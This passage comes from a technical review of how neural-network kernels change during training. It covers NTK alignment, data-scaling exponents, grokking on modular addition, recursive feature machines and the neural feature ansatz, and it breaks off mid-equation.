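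Any kernel chosen before seeing the labels gives predictions that are linear in the labels. The best such kernel is E[F(x)F(x')], where F is the target function and the expectation is taken before any labels are seen, and it gives the best linear predictor. If the target comes from a Gaussian process with mean zero, no other predictor does better, so adapting the kernel to the labels gains nothing. For other distributions of targets, the best predictor may be non-linear in the labels, and a kernel that changes with the labels can reproduce that dependence.

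Simon also trained a small convolutional network on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images split into two classes, animals that people cannot safely ride and things that they can. The kernel's alignment rose on the training and test sets, but was higher on the training set. Its effective rank fell at first, then rose as the network began to overfit, as Baratin and colleagues had seen with noisy labels.

### How the error falls with more data

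Comparing test errors at a single dataset size can make a network and a kernel look closer than they are, because which one has the lower error may change with the size of the dataset. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, therefore compared how fast the error falls as the number of training examples n grows. They fitted each curve with a power law n^(−b), allowing for an error floor. A larger exponent b means the model benefits more from additional data.

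Their main task was to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, a large collection of artificial images that resemble CIFAR-10. They used a convolutional network with the NTK scaling, so that the network and its kernels would coincide at infinite width. Like Long, they fitted their kernels from scratch.

| Model | Exponent b | Reduction in error from ten times as much data |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.307 | 2.03-fold |
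| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | 1.63-fold |
| Empirical NTK at initialization | 0.185 | 1.53-fold |
| Empirical NTK after training on 16,000 examples | 0.103 | 1.27-fold |
| Empirical NTK after training on 64,000 examples | 0.097 | 1.25-fold |

The reductions in the last column exclude the error floor. The first three models ranked in the same order when the task was to tell odd from even house numbers in photographs, with exponents of 0.28, 0.22 and 0.19.

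The trained kernels have low exponents because they already contain much of what the network learned from its training examples, so they do well with few labels and gain less from more. Training on more data still improved the kernel, and the one from 64,000 examples had lower error than the one from 16,000. Vyas and colleagues conclude that no kernel frozen after a fixed amount of data can reproduce the network's curve, since the kernel has to keep improving as the dataset grows.

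In one experiment, a network was trained on m examples, and its kernel was then extracted and used to fit only 500 examples. The test error kept falling as m rose from 500 to about a million. The regression always used 500 labels, so the improvement came from the kernel.

When the kernel was instead learned from as many examples as the regression used, the two steps together matched the network, whether the regression used the network's own training examples or the same number of fresh ones. The result with fresh examples is better evidence of alignment with the signal, because a spike that only reflected the old labels would not help fit new ones. However, the task had no label noise, so the experiment does not measure how much noise the kernel would have picked up.

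### Width and learning rate

Vyas and colleagues also varied the width with 4,000 training examples. As the network widened, the initial kernel's error kept falling toward that of the infinite-width NTK. The network's own error fell at first and then rose toward the same value from below. The rise was stronger on the house numbers, where they could use wider networks. One would expect this under the NTK scaling.

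The learning rate affected the exponent more than the width did. Tripling the learning rate raised the network's exponent from 0.307 to 0.333, and dividing it by ten lowered the exponent to 0.262. At a thousandth of the original rate, the exponent was 0.204, between those of the two untrained kernels. Most of the network's advantage in this setting therefore came from training with a high learning rate.

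On a simpler artificial task, the researchers could lower the learning rate until the result stopped changing. The network still beat both kernels, although it did even better at higher rates. So useful feature learning may not require a large learning rate, but training slowly enough to test this on the images was impractical.

### When the kernel stops improving

Fort and colleagues described training as a short, chaotic phase followed by a stable one. They defined the difference in shape between two kernels as one minus the cosine of the angle between their matrices, and the kernel's velocity as its change in shape per unit of time. The velocity fell sharply in the first few epochs and then levelled off above zero. It did the same at a constant learning rate, so cuts in the learning rate cannot have caused the slowdown.

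Fort and colleagues copied a network at different points in training, then continued training the copies on differently ordered data. Copies made at the very start ended in separate regions of low error, with a barrier of higher error on the straight line between them. The barrier almost disappeared when the copies were made after about two to five epochs, around the time of the slowdown.

Vyas and colleagues dispute that the kernel enters a slower phase. They extracted the kernel at many times during training, fitted it to all 64,000 training examples and plotted its test error on log-log axes. For about the first 140 steps, less than half an epoch, the kernel hardly improved and the network behaved like its initial linearization. The kernel's test error then fell along a roughly straight line until the network fitted more than 95 per cent of its training data, after 32 epochs.

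The choice of axes explains much of the disagreement. Suppose a kernel's error halves whenever training time quadruples, from 40 per cent at epoch 1 to 20 at epoch 4, 10 at epoch 16 and 5 at epoch 64. On ordinary axes, this looks like a burst of learning followed by a plateau, but on logarithmic axes it is a straight line. So one group can be right that most of the absolute gain comes early, and the other that the kernel keeps improving. The findings about barriers between copies do not depend on the axes and still support a distinct early phase.

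A constant velocity also doesn't show whether the kernel is drifting steadily or moving back and forth. In *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained VGG-16 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and measured how far later kernels were from a reference kernel taken after the early phase. The distance rose at first and then stayed nearly constant, so the kernel kept changing but remained within a narrow cone of shapes.

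To see whether this late movement matters, they switched from normal to linearized training at different times and stopped every run after 10,000 steps. Test performance generally improved the later they switched, especially after step 2,000, when the early phase was over. The late phase was therefore not lazy, because with a fixed kernel the time of the switch should have made little difference. As in the experiments of Fort and colleagues, the linearized networks kept what they had learned before the switch, so the gain may not have come from the kernel at that moment.

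The two phases do not always occur either. In *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics* (2025), an earlier version of the work, Zhou and colleagues report a case in which the kernel kept changing throughout training and never settled into a cone. They do not know what determines whether the kernel settles.

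## Delayed generalization as a test

In most of the experiments so far, networks fitted their training data and improved on new data at about the same time, so it was hard to tell whether a change in the kernel was related to fitting or to generalization. In grokking, by contrast, a network fits its training set early, but its test accuracy stays poor for thousands more steps and then rises, sometimes to 100 per cent. Power and colleagues first reported this in 2022, for small networks learning arithmetic. If alignment with the signal makes a network generalize, alignment should keep rising after training accuracy has levelled off, and test accuracy should rise with it.

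### Addition on a clock

The usual task is modular addition. Given two whole numbers a and b below a prime p, the network must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 97, 60 + 50 gives 13. There are 9,409 possible pairs, and researchers train on some of them and test on the rest. The network receives each number as a list of 97 entries, one of them 1 and the others 0, so the input does not encode that 13 is next to 14.

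Networks that grok this task use Fourier features, which place the numbers around a circle. For a frequency k, the features of a are cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p), the position of a when the numbers wind around the circle k times. Products of a's and b's features with the same frequency combine into cos(2πk(a + b)/p), by the addition formula for cosines. The network can then score each candidate answer c by

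Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), with k running from 1 to (p − 1)/2.

For the right answer every term is 1, so the sum is 14 when p = 29. For any wrong answer the sum is −½. Some networks use only a few of the frequencies, which narrows the gap.

This makes modular addition a convenient test of alignment, because the experimenter knows the signal's directions in advance and doesn't have to infer them from the training labels.

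### A late passage from lazy to rich

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, proposed that a grokking network begins in the lazy regime. It first fits the training data with nearly its initial kernel, which gives a solution that generalizes badly, and its features change only later. For this to happen, they argue, the initial kernel must be poorly aligned with the labels, training must start lazy, and the training set must be large enough for the network to generalize eventually but not so large that training and test loss fall together.

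Their main example is a two-layer network with N hidden units and output

f(x) = (α/N) Σᵢ φ(wᵢ·x), where φ(h) = h + εh²/2,

which learns the target ½(β·x)². Here α is the output scale, and ε controls how much weight the initial kernel gives to quadratic functions. Both the NTK and the test loss depend on the weights only through their average w̄ and the average M of the matrices wᵢwᵢ'. The test loss is zero when w̄ = 0 and M = ββ'/(αε), and the quadratic part of the kernel then favours β alone. In this model, a network can't generalize perfectly unless its kernel aligns with the signal.

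The test loss rose at first because the network was fitting a quadratic target with its initial kernel, which favours linear functions. After 1,000 to 2,000 passes through the data, M began to align with ββ' and the test loss fell. Kumar and colleagues used no weight decay, and the weights grew during training. This contradicts earlier accounts that attribute grokking to weight decay shrinking the weights.

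A larger α lengthened the delay and a small enough α removed it. The same was true of a network trained on MNIST and a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition. Lowering ε also lengthened the delay but gave a lower final test loss, because the network had to change its features more. In another experiment, the labels came from an eigenvector of the initial kernel. The network generalized at once with the first eigenvector, grokked with the 70th, and never generalized with the 100th.

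Earlier experiments showed that the output scale affects more than the features, and Kumar and colleagues do not derive how long the delay should be. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) formally analyzes the two phases, fast convergence to the lazy solution and then a slow drift toward the rich one, which weight decay can trigger or speed up. But Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) point out in *To Grok Grokking* that nobody had rigorously proved that moving from lazy to rich training produces grokking.

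### The error that weight decay leaves behind

An exact fit would stop the kernel, but Pracher and colleagues argue that weight decay keeps it moving, because shrinking every parameter slightly at each step prevents an exact fit. Doubling all the weights of a two-layer ReLU network without biases multiplies its output by four, and it follows that weight decay of strength λ pulls the output toward zero at the rate 2λ. Training pulls it back toward the labels at a rate equal to the kernel's eigenvalue S. If the kernel is fixed, the share of the target that remains unlearned along an eigenvector is therefore

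2λ / (S + 2λ).

The remaining error, relative to the target, is largest in the directions where the kernel is weakest. With λ = 0.01, it is 1 per cent where S = 2 but 50 per cent where S = 0.02. The network can still classify every training example correctly, because the correct class only needs to have the highest score.

Pracher and colleagues then follow a single Fourier direction. Let y > 0 be the target's component along it, r the residual and S the strength of the kernel. If this direction mixes little with the others, then approximately

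dr/dt = −(S + 2λ)r − 2λy,

dS/dt = −ar − 2λS.

The coupling a comes from the equation for the kernel's motion and measures how much a push on the output along this direction strengthens the kernel there. After the initial fit the output falls slightly short of the target, so r is negative. If a is positive, the term −ar makes the kernel grow while −2λS shrinks it. The two balance at

S* = −λ + √(λ² + ay) and r* = −2λS*/a.

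A direction that is absent from the target has y = 0, and its kernel strength decays to nothing.

The residual adjusts much faster than the kernel, so one can set r to −2λy/(S + 2λ) at every moment. This leaves

dS/dt = 2λ(ay/(S + 2λ) − S).

The factor 2λ determines how fast S grows. With a = y = 1 and weak decay, S takes a time of about 0.24/λ to grow from 0.25 to 0.8. Each training step advances time by an amount proportional to the learning rate η, so the number of steps before the network generalizes should be proportional to 1/(ηλ).

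Stronger decay thus speeds up grokking only up to a point, because it also lowers S*. If generalization requires S = 0.8 in this example, λ must stay below 0.225. Growth becomes very slow near that limit, and stronger decay can prevent the network from fitting its training data.

Test accuracy can jump even though the equations describe smooth growth. A test prediction becomes correct when the right answer's score exceeds the highest score among the wrong answers. If this happens at similar values of S for many test examples, accuracy rises abruptly.

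### Tests on thousands of networks

To test the timing, Pracher and colleagues trained 7,560 two-layer networks on addition modulo 23 for 24,000 steps each, one for every combination of 84 learning rates η and 90 weight decays λ. Networks with a small product ηλ memorized the training pairs but did not generalize before training ended, while those with a larger product grokked. Networks with very strong decay either lost their fit to the training pairs or never fitted them. Among the networks that grokked, the step at which test accuracy first reached 10 per cent was proportional to 1/(ηλ), as predicted.

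The boundary between memorizing and grokking also had roughly the predicted shape. At weak decay, the learning rate needed for grokking fell as λ^(−1.17), while the fitted curve gives λ^(−0.90). But the curve has four adjustable constants, and their fitted values, taken literally, imply that the kernel has to grow by only 0.03 per cent before the network generalizes. Pracher and colleagues treat the constants as effective values that do not measure the kernel's growth, so the grid supports the timing law much better than it supports the proposed cause.

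They also trained 1,890 one-block transformers on a 42 by 45 grid. Transformers violate the scaling assumption behind the equations, but the time to reach 80 per cent test accuracy was again proportional to 1/(ηλ), with a median of about 0.92/(ηλ) steps.

The theory's first limit is its assumption that a is positive. Pracher and colleagues state that this is a condition on the training dynamics and does not follow from their other assumptions. It holds in the simplest case, a network with two parameters and output f = uv. The coupling there is 4f, which is positive once the output has the same sign as the label, as it does in any network that has roughly fitted its data. The assumption is not guaranteed to hold in larger networks.

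The second limit, which Pracher and colleagues acknowledge, is that linear models with fixed features follow the same timing law. This limit is more serious than the first for anyone who wants to use grokking as evidence of feature learning.

### Grokking with fixed features

Xu and colleagues proved that ridge regression can grok. Their model is linear in its parameters and has more features than training examples, so some directions in parameter space have no effect on the training predictions. Random initialization also puts large weights in these directions, which spoils predictions on new inputs. Gradient descent fits the training data quickly, but only weight decay shrinks the harmful weights, multiplying them by 1 − ηλ at each step. Generalization is therefore delayed by leftover noise from initialization, while the features never change.

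In one of Xu and colleagues' set-ups, with 1,000 features, 100 examples, η = 1 and weight decay λ = 0.0001, the bounds imply that the model fits its data within about 1,500 steps but doesn't generalize before about step 12,000. Making λ ten times smaller makes the bound on generalization time ten times larger. They also trained both layers of a ReLU network to output zero everywhere, and the delay before it generalized depended on the weight decay in a similar way.

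Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, solved linear models trained with momentum, where each step also carries over a fraction m of the previous one. If the decay is weak, the delay is proportional to (1 − m)/(ηλ). Kim also trained networks on modular addition, and a log-log plot of the measured delay against this quantity had a slope of 1.01. The theory of fixed features therefore predicts the timing about as well as the theory of moving features does on the same kind of task. Kim notes that the fixed-feature theory leaves out features created by learning, and that this omission matters quantitatively on modular addition.

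Grokking does not even require weight decay. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, analysed a linear model that learns a linear target from Gaussian inputs. Training follows the directions in which the training inputs happen to vary most, and errors in the other directions take longer to disappear. If q is the number of input dimensions divided by the number of examples, and q is below 1, the delay is about

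log(1/(1 − √q)) / (2η(1 − √q)²).

It is about 0.4/η for q = 0.1 and 560/η for q = 0.9. Levi and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if its error fell below a threshold. The test loss declined smoothly, and accuracy jumped only because many errors crossed the threshold together. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) reports another case without weight decay. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) found delays in linear models and Gaussian processes, and showed that adding irrelevant input dimensions could lengthen them.

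Fixed features do not always produce a delay, however. Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026), in *Structured Features Overfit Where Random Features Grok*, gave a linear model the Fourier features for subtraction modulo 97 and trained it on 3,763 pairs with a weight decay of 0.01. With the 1,089 lowest-frequency features active, test accuracy reached 100 per cent without a delay. With 4,225 active, it never exceeded 18.5 per cent, although the right feature was still among them. Kam and colleagues expect the delay to return as weight decay approaches zero, so their result depends on the strength of the decay as well as on the features.

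Amir (2026) gives the most general warning against this test in *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization*. Amir constructed models with fixed features in which the delay becomes arbitrarily long while the eventual rise in accuracy becomes arbitrarily abrupt. It is enough for the kernel to learn some patterns much more slowly than others. Amir also proved that training behaviour alone cannot in general reveal whether or when a model will generalize. A long delay followed by a sudden jump is therefore no evidence that features have moved, and one has to examine the kernel to find out whether they have.

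### The kernel during the delay

Pracher and colleagues tracked the NTK of a network trained on addition modulo 97. They averaged it over examples with the same answer, which gave a 97-by-97 matrix of similarities between answers. Between steps 3,000 and 20,000, a periodic pattern in this matrix grew stronger and its leading eigenvectors became more wave-like, as the Fourier solution requires. Training accuracy had already levelled off for much of that time. A model with fixed features can't reproduce these changes in the kernel, even if it accurately predicts the delay in generalization.

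*Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) compared the kernel with the individual Fourier features. The network had 512 hidden units with a squaring activation and learned addition modulo 29. After training, the kernel's eigenvalues formed two plateaus of 56 each. The eigenvectors of the first plateau spanned the features of a and b separately, and those of the second spanned the features of a + b and a − b. A perfect match would score 28. The first plateau scored 27.54 for the features of a, and the second scored 26.53 for those of a + b, while random vectors scored about 1.8.

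Only the second plateau is evidence of feature learning, because the first already matched the features of a and b at initialization. The second plateau's match with the features of a + b started low and rose smoothly, fastest around when test accuracy began to climb. But this plateau also contains the features of a − b, which are irrelevant to the answer. They appear because squaring a sum of cosines produces both kinds of term. The kernel therefore reflects what the network computes, including by-products that cancel before the output.

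A one-layer transformer used only two frequencies, and the leading eigenvectors of several of its layers almost perfectly matched the corresponding features of a and b. Lin also tested Gemma-3-270M, a small pretrained language model, on passages from children's stories. There, the kernel's leading eigenvectors matched grammatical features, such as parts of speech, better than the main directions of variation in the model's activations did.

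These measurements show that the kernel aligns during the delay, but they don't show that alignment causes the delay to end. To test this, Pracher and colleagues trained 40 pairs of networks on addition modulo 97, with the same initial weights and data within each pair. For the first 3,000 of 30,000 steps, one network in each pair had an extra penalty that pulled its answer-by-answer kernel toward that of a separately trained network. On average, these networks reached 50 per cent test accuracy at about step 13,500, long after the penalty had ended, compared with step 20,200 for the others.

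This is good evidence that early alignment makes networks generalize sooner, though it doesn't show that alignment lowers the final error. The penalty changed the whole kernel, and its target came from a network trained on a different selection of pairs, so the penalty may have given the networks information about the task in some way other than through alignment. Pulling some networks toward an unrelated kernel would help separate the effect of alignment from that of the penalty.

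### Two speeds of learning

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) found that hidden features change before test accuracy begins to rise, which would not happen if grokking were a clean switch from lazy to rich training. They split each network into its final linear layer, the readout, and everything before it, which produces the representation. They measured the representation by projecting it onto random subspaces and finding the smallest number of dimensions in which the classes could still be linearly separated, where a smaller number means a better representation.

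They applied this to modular addition, to composing permutations of five objects and to finding the parity of three hidden bits among 40. Depending on the task and architecture, roughly 20 to 80 per cent of the total improvement on training inputs, and about 5 to 50 per cent on test inputs, came before test accuracy started to rise. This rules out a strict version of the lazy-to-rich account, in which the features do not change during the delay. It is compatible with a looser version in which the features change too slowly to help at first, and Kumar and colleagues' own model requires only slow feature learning.

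Chou and colleagues also measured the hidden-feature kernel's alignment with the labels, separately for training and test examples. Alignment was higher on the training examples, and the gap was usually widest after the network had fitted them but before it began to generalize. The gap then shrank as test accuracy rose, and it was much smaller in comparable networks that did not grok. Because alignment with training labels develops before alignment with held-out labels, a researcher who measured only the former would conclude too early that the network was ready to generalize.

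The NTK can also change substantially before test accuracy improves. Pracher and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues that found this in image classifiers with delayed generalization. The geometry of the hidden representations followed the gain in test accuracy more closely than the NTK did.

Some reported cases of grokking may not involve better features. Kumar and colleagues used an MNIST example in which the initial weights are several times larger than usual and the training set has only 1,000 images. Chou and colleagues found that the representation in such a network got worse during the delay, and that the readout overfitted the training images. The delay disappeared with ordinary initial weights and the full training set. These findings weaken the MNIST example as evidence for late feature learning, even though changing the output scale controls its delay.

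Label noise can also separate alignment from generalization. Chou and colleagues trained a network on partly mislabelled data, whose test accuracy first fell and then recovered. During the recovery, the network's hidden-feature kernel aligned more with the noisy training labels than with the clean labels of either training or test examples.

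## Kernel machines that learn features

Kernel regression uses fixed features, but a kernel machine can learn features if one fits it, uses the fitted function to build a better kernel, and fits it again. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues introduced the best-known version of this method in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022), basing it on a hypothesis about how trained neural networks weight their inputs. *Science* published the work in 2024.

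### The average gradient outer product

Tangent features are gradients with respect to the parameters. The new method uses the gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓf(x), which measures how fast the output changes as each input coordinate changes. The average gradient outer product is the matrix

G = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓf(xᵢ) ∇ₓf(xᵢ)'.

For any unit vector v, v'Gv is the average squared slope of the output along v. The eigenvectors of G with the largest eigenvalues are therefore the input directions to which the output is most sensitive.

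Suppose f(x) = x₁² + x₂/2, where x₁ and x₂ are independent standard Gaussians. The gradient is (2x₁, ½), so over many inputs G has 4 and 0.25 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The average squared slope is 16 times as large along x₁ as along x₂. The plain average of the gradient is (0, ½), which misses x₁ because the positive and negative slopes along x₁ cancel. A similar cancellation keeps a network's first gradient step from finding a target without a linear part. Squaring the slopes avoids the cancellation, but it requires a fitted function whose slopes are already informative.

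### The neural feature ansatz

If W is a layer's weight matrix, its Gram matrix W'W measures how strongly the layer responds to each direction of its input. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed that in a trained network W'W is proportional to G, with the gradients taken with respect to that layer's input. This proposal is called the neural feature ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess at the form of a solution). Later versions allow W'W to be proportional to Gˢ for some s > 0.

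To test it, they trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular classification tasks. They subtracted the initial weights before computing W'W. The median correlation between the entries of the two matrices was above 0.85. In four tasks with celebrity portraits, the correlation in the first layer was at least 0.97.

The learned features sometimes differed from the intended ones. A network that detected lipstick with 91 per cent accuracy relied on the eyes. Giving every test portrait the same lips lowered its accuracy by about 4 points, while giving every portrait the same eyes lowered it by 27.

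In one of the cases they proved, the ansatz holds whatever the label is. In this case, only the first layer is trained, starting from zero, on a single example x. Every gradient step adds a multiple of x' to each row of W, so W always has the form ux' for some vector u. The network's input gradient is W' times another vector, so it is a multiple of x. Both W'W and G are therefore multiples of xx'. Their proofs for more than one example have other restrictions, such as a single gradient step or random outer layers that stay fixed.

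### The recursive feature machine

Radhakrishnan and colleagues used the same matrix to give a kernel machine features. Their kernel is

K_M(x, x') = exp(−γ √((x − x')'M(x − x'))),

where γ is a constant and the matrix M determines how much each input direction contributes to the distance between two inputs. The algorithm, called the recursive feature machine, works as follows:

1. Set M to the identity, so that all directions count equally.
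2. Fit the training labels by kernel regression with K_M.
3. Compute G for the fitted function at the training inputs.
4. Replace M with G and return to step 2.

Later versions often use the square root of G in the last step. Either way, changing M is equivalent to multiplying the inputs by M^½ and keeping the original kernel, much as a large gradient step stretches the input space of a wide network.

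In the two-input example with γ = 1, two inputs one unit apart start with a similarity of 0.37, whichever direction separates them. If the first fit is accurate, their similarity under the next kernel is 0.14 when they differ only in x₁ and 0.61 when they differ only in x₂. Regression with the new kernel can therefore follow finer changes along x₁ while averaging over more examples along x₂.

Each round fits the labels from scratch and only M carries over, so any improvement between rounds must come from the kernel. A network linearized partway through training also benefits from its earlier predictions. Radhakrishnan and colleagues demonstrated improvement through the kernel with 553 photographs of planes and trucks, each with a small star in the corner whose colour indicated the class. The machine's training accuracy was 100 per cent in every round, but its test accuracy rose from 55.8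 to 100 per cent as M concentrated on the star.

The machine also groks modular addition. In *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) trained it on half of the pairs for addition modulo 61, and it reached 100 per cent test accuracy after a delay. M developed blocks in which each row is the row above shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a block are Fourier waves, the features that neural networks use for this task. The features changed during this delay, without a neural network or gradient descent.

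In another test, the label depended on the product of four hidden bits out of 50. There are 230,300 possible products of four bits, and a kernel that treats all bits alike weights them all equally. With 50,000 examples, the recursive feature machine learned the task, and M concentrated on the four relevant bits.

### Accuracy on tabular data

Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared their machine with other methods on the 121 classification tasks.

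| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Recursive feature machine | 85.37% |
| The same kernel with M fixed at the identity | 83.76% |
| Kernel regression with the NTK | 82.70% |
| Random forest | 81.96% |
| Neural network | 79.37% |

The first two methods differ only in feature learning, which removed about a tenth of the errors and tended to help more on larger datasets. The fixed kernel already beat the neural network by 4.4 points, and feature learning added only 1.6, for a total lead of 6. These tasks therefore give better evidence that learned features help a kernel than that they explain the success of neural networks.

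A recursive feature machine learns a single matrix M for the whole dataset, even if different inputs matter in different parts of it. In *xRFM*, Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) split the data in two at the median along the top eigenvector of G, and repeated this until each part had at most about 60,000 examples. They then trained a separate recursive feature machine on each part. On a benchmark of 100 regression datasets, this method had the lowest error of 32 methods, which included boosted decision trees and a pretrained transformer for tabular data. It was also significantly better on these datasets than a fixed kernel and the original recursive feature machine. On 200 classification datasets, it ranked third.

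Researchers have also used recursive feature machines to monitor and steer AI models, according to *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026). These machines do not match neural networks on every task, and *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) modifies the algorithm to narrow the gap on mathematical tasks with corrupted data.

The algorithm's weak point is its first round, where G comes from a kernel not yet adapted to the task. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) shows that even when the first fit captures mainly the simplest part of the target, its G can identify all the directions on which the target depends. One update then amplifies those directions and leaves the others almost unchanged. But *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) proves that, in a setting with Gaussian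 inputs, the relevant directions make up a vanishing share of G.

These results need not conflict. A direction of strength 5 stands out among 1,000 directions of strength 0.1, but it accounts for less than 5 per cent of the total strength, so it might still take several rounds to dominate the distances between inputs.

### How gradient descent produces the ansatz

Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, explained why W'W and G come to resemble each other in networks. Let h = Wx be the vector of pre-activations, the values that enter a layer's activation function, and let g(x) be the gradient of the output with respect to h. They call g(x) the pre-activation tangent features. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the layer's input is W'g(x), so

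G = W'QW, where Q = (1/n) Σᵢ g(xᵢ)g(xᵢ)'.

This identity holds for any network, trained or not. If Q is a multiple of the identity matrix, the ansatz holds automatically. Otherwise, the ansatz depends on whether W's output directions line up with the eigenvectors of Q.

They tested this on a target made of products of neighbouring coordinates, with five relevant inputs. After training, Q was far from the identity, but W'W and G had a correlation of 0.93. Replacing Q with a matrix that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors lowered the correlation to 0.53. The shared factor W thus produces much of the resemblance by itself, and the alignment between W and Q adds the rest.

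The alignment comes from the form of the gradient. For the squared loss, each example changes W by a multiple of g(xᵢ)xᵢ', so the weights move along the same vectors g(xᵢ) that make up Q. Let ΔW be the change in the weights since initialization, X the matrix whose rows are the layer's inputs, R the diagonal matrix of residuals and T the matrix of inner products g(xᵢ)·g(xⱼ). At the start of training,

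ΔW'ΔW is proportional to X'RTRX, and ΔW'QΔW is proportional to X'RT²RX.

The two expressions differ only in the power of T, so they are proportional if the nonzero eigenvalues of T are equal. Beaglehole and colleagues proved that their correlation tends to 1 for a very wide two-layer network with zero initial output, inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, and a target with a linear part. The proof covers only the very start of training. They also constructed datasets on which this early correlation is low, so the form of the gradient does not guarantee the ansatz for all data.

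In fully connected, convolutional and attention layers, the correlation was consistently higher for ΔW than for W, because W still contains its random initial values. To strengthen the alignment, Beaglehole and colleagues fixed the length of each layer's update, large in the first layer and small in the others. Both correlations then approached 1 even when the initial weights were large, and W'W came to resemble the gradient outer product of the true target. With ordinary training from the same initial weights, W'W stayed close to the identity.

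### Alignment without labels

The ansatz describes a different kind of alignment from the one researchers measure between the NTK and the labels. It compares two matrices that both come from the network, neither of which involves the labels directly. The residuals enter both early expressions in the same way, so label noise need not disturb the match. A network that has memorized random labels could satisfy the ansatz.

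The two kinds of alignment are related because the vectors g(x) also appear in the layer's contribution to the NTK. But Q averages over the examples, which discards information about which inputs have similar tangent features. The ansatz therefore cannot by itself establish that the NTK has moved toward the signal. That also requires knowing that the network's G reflects the true target.

Even a match with the target's G is an unreliable guide to accuracy, as Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) show with two examples in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*. A predictor that equals the target plus a large constant has the same G as the target but predicts badly. Conversely, the predictor x₂ approximates the target 0.1 cos(100x₁) + x₂ with an error of at most 0.1, but the cosine between their outer products is only 0.02. This is because the target's average squared slope is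 about 50 along x₁ and 1 along x₂, while the predictor has no slope along x₁.

### Where the ansatz fails

The power in the ansatz depends on the architecture. In a two-layer linear network W₂W₁x, suppose the layers start balanced, meaning that W₂'W₂ = W₁W₁'. Training in very small steps preserves this equality, so

G = W₁'W₂'W₂W₁ = (W₁'W₁)².

W₁'W₁ thus equals the square root of G exactly. Tansley and colleagues extended this result to L layers, where W₁'W₁ equals G to the power 1/L. If G is 16 times as strong along one direction as along another, W₁'W₁ is 4 times as strong along that direction in a two-layer network and twice as strong in a four-layer one. If the layers are not balanced, weight decay eventually makes the relation hold.

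For non-linear networks, the ansatz can fail for every power of G. Tansley and colleagues consider the target ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) and a network with two hidden units, one for each input. W'W is then the identity. The target's slope in each input is 1 for half of the time, and both slopes are 1 for a quarter of the time, so G has ½ on its diagonal and ¼ elsewhere. No positive power of G is proportional to the identity, although the network fits the target perfectly. The cosine between W'W and G is still 0.89, so a high correlation in an experiment does not mean that the ansatz holds exactly.

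Boix-Adsera and colleagues found a more extreme case by making the important inputs rare. Their target is 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, but all but about one in 100,000 inputs are the point (1, 1, 0, 0). The output there is sensitive only to x₁ and x₂, so they dominate G. The weights still have to represent the much larger coefficient of x₃x₄, so W'W is concentrated on x₃ and x₄. After a million training steps, the cosine between W'W and G was below 0.068.

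The optimizer matters too. *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) studies polar updates, which give every direction of a gradient matrix equal strength. In ReLU networks trained this way, 83 to 90 per cent of G lay in the relevant directions, compared with 29 to 50 per cent of the weights' squared size. This rules out proportionality in those networks, but a relation with another power is still possible.

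### A relation that holds at convergence

Boix-Adsera and colleagues replaced the ansatz with a relation they could derive. Suppose that training with weight decay of strength λ has converged, so that the gradient of the penalized loss with respect to W is zero. If ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, then

λW = −(1/n) Σᵢ (∂ℓᵢ/∂h)xᵢ'.

Multiplying both sides by W' and dividing by λ gives

W'W = −(1/(λn)) Σᵢ (∇ₓℓᵢ)xᵢ'.

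This is the Features at Convergence Theorem. It has no adjustable exponent, and it applies to any layer if x stands for that layer's input. In the example with rare inputs, the cosine similarity between the two sides was 0.994. In five-layer networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, this relation generally fitted the final weights better than the ansatz did.

The theorem is less informative about how features develop, because its two sides are only weakly correlated for most of training. It also holds at every point where training can stop, including points where the network has memorized noise.

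Nyström (2026), in *A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, instead weakens the ansatz to require only that W'W and G share their eigenvectors, whatever their eigenvalues. The two-unit ReLU network meets this condition because every vector is an eigenvector of the identity. But Nyström shows that gradient descent with very small steps does not guarantee even this weaker condition. In his experiments, the loss fell about a thousandfold, but a related mismatch between the layer's weights and the pattern of active units did not decrease.

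### Noise as a possible cause

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics*, proposed that noise in training encourages such alignment, which gradient descent alone may not guarantee. Their theory concerns the whole NTK, K, as it changes during training. It treats training as a random process and assigns each state a free energy, which is lower for more probable states.

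One part of the free energy is ½r'K⁻¹r, where r is the residual. For fixed eigenvalues of K, it is smallest when r lies along the top eigenvector, which is the familiar alignment with the remaining error. The other relevant part depends on how many parameter settings produce each function. Let B be a matrix that measures how quickly this number falls as the function changes in a given direction. The free energy then contains the term

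(σ²/2) log det(I + KB),

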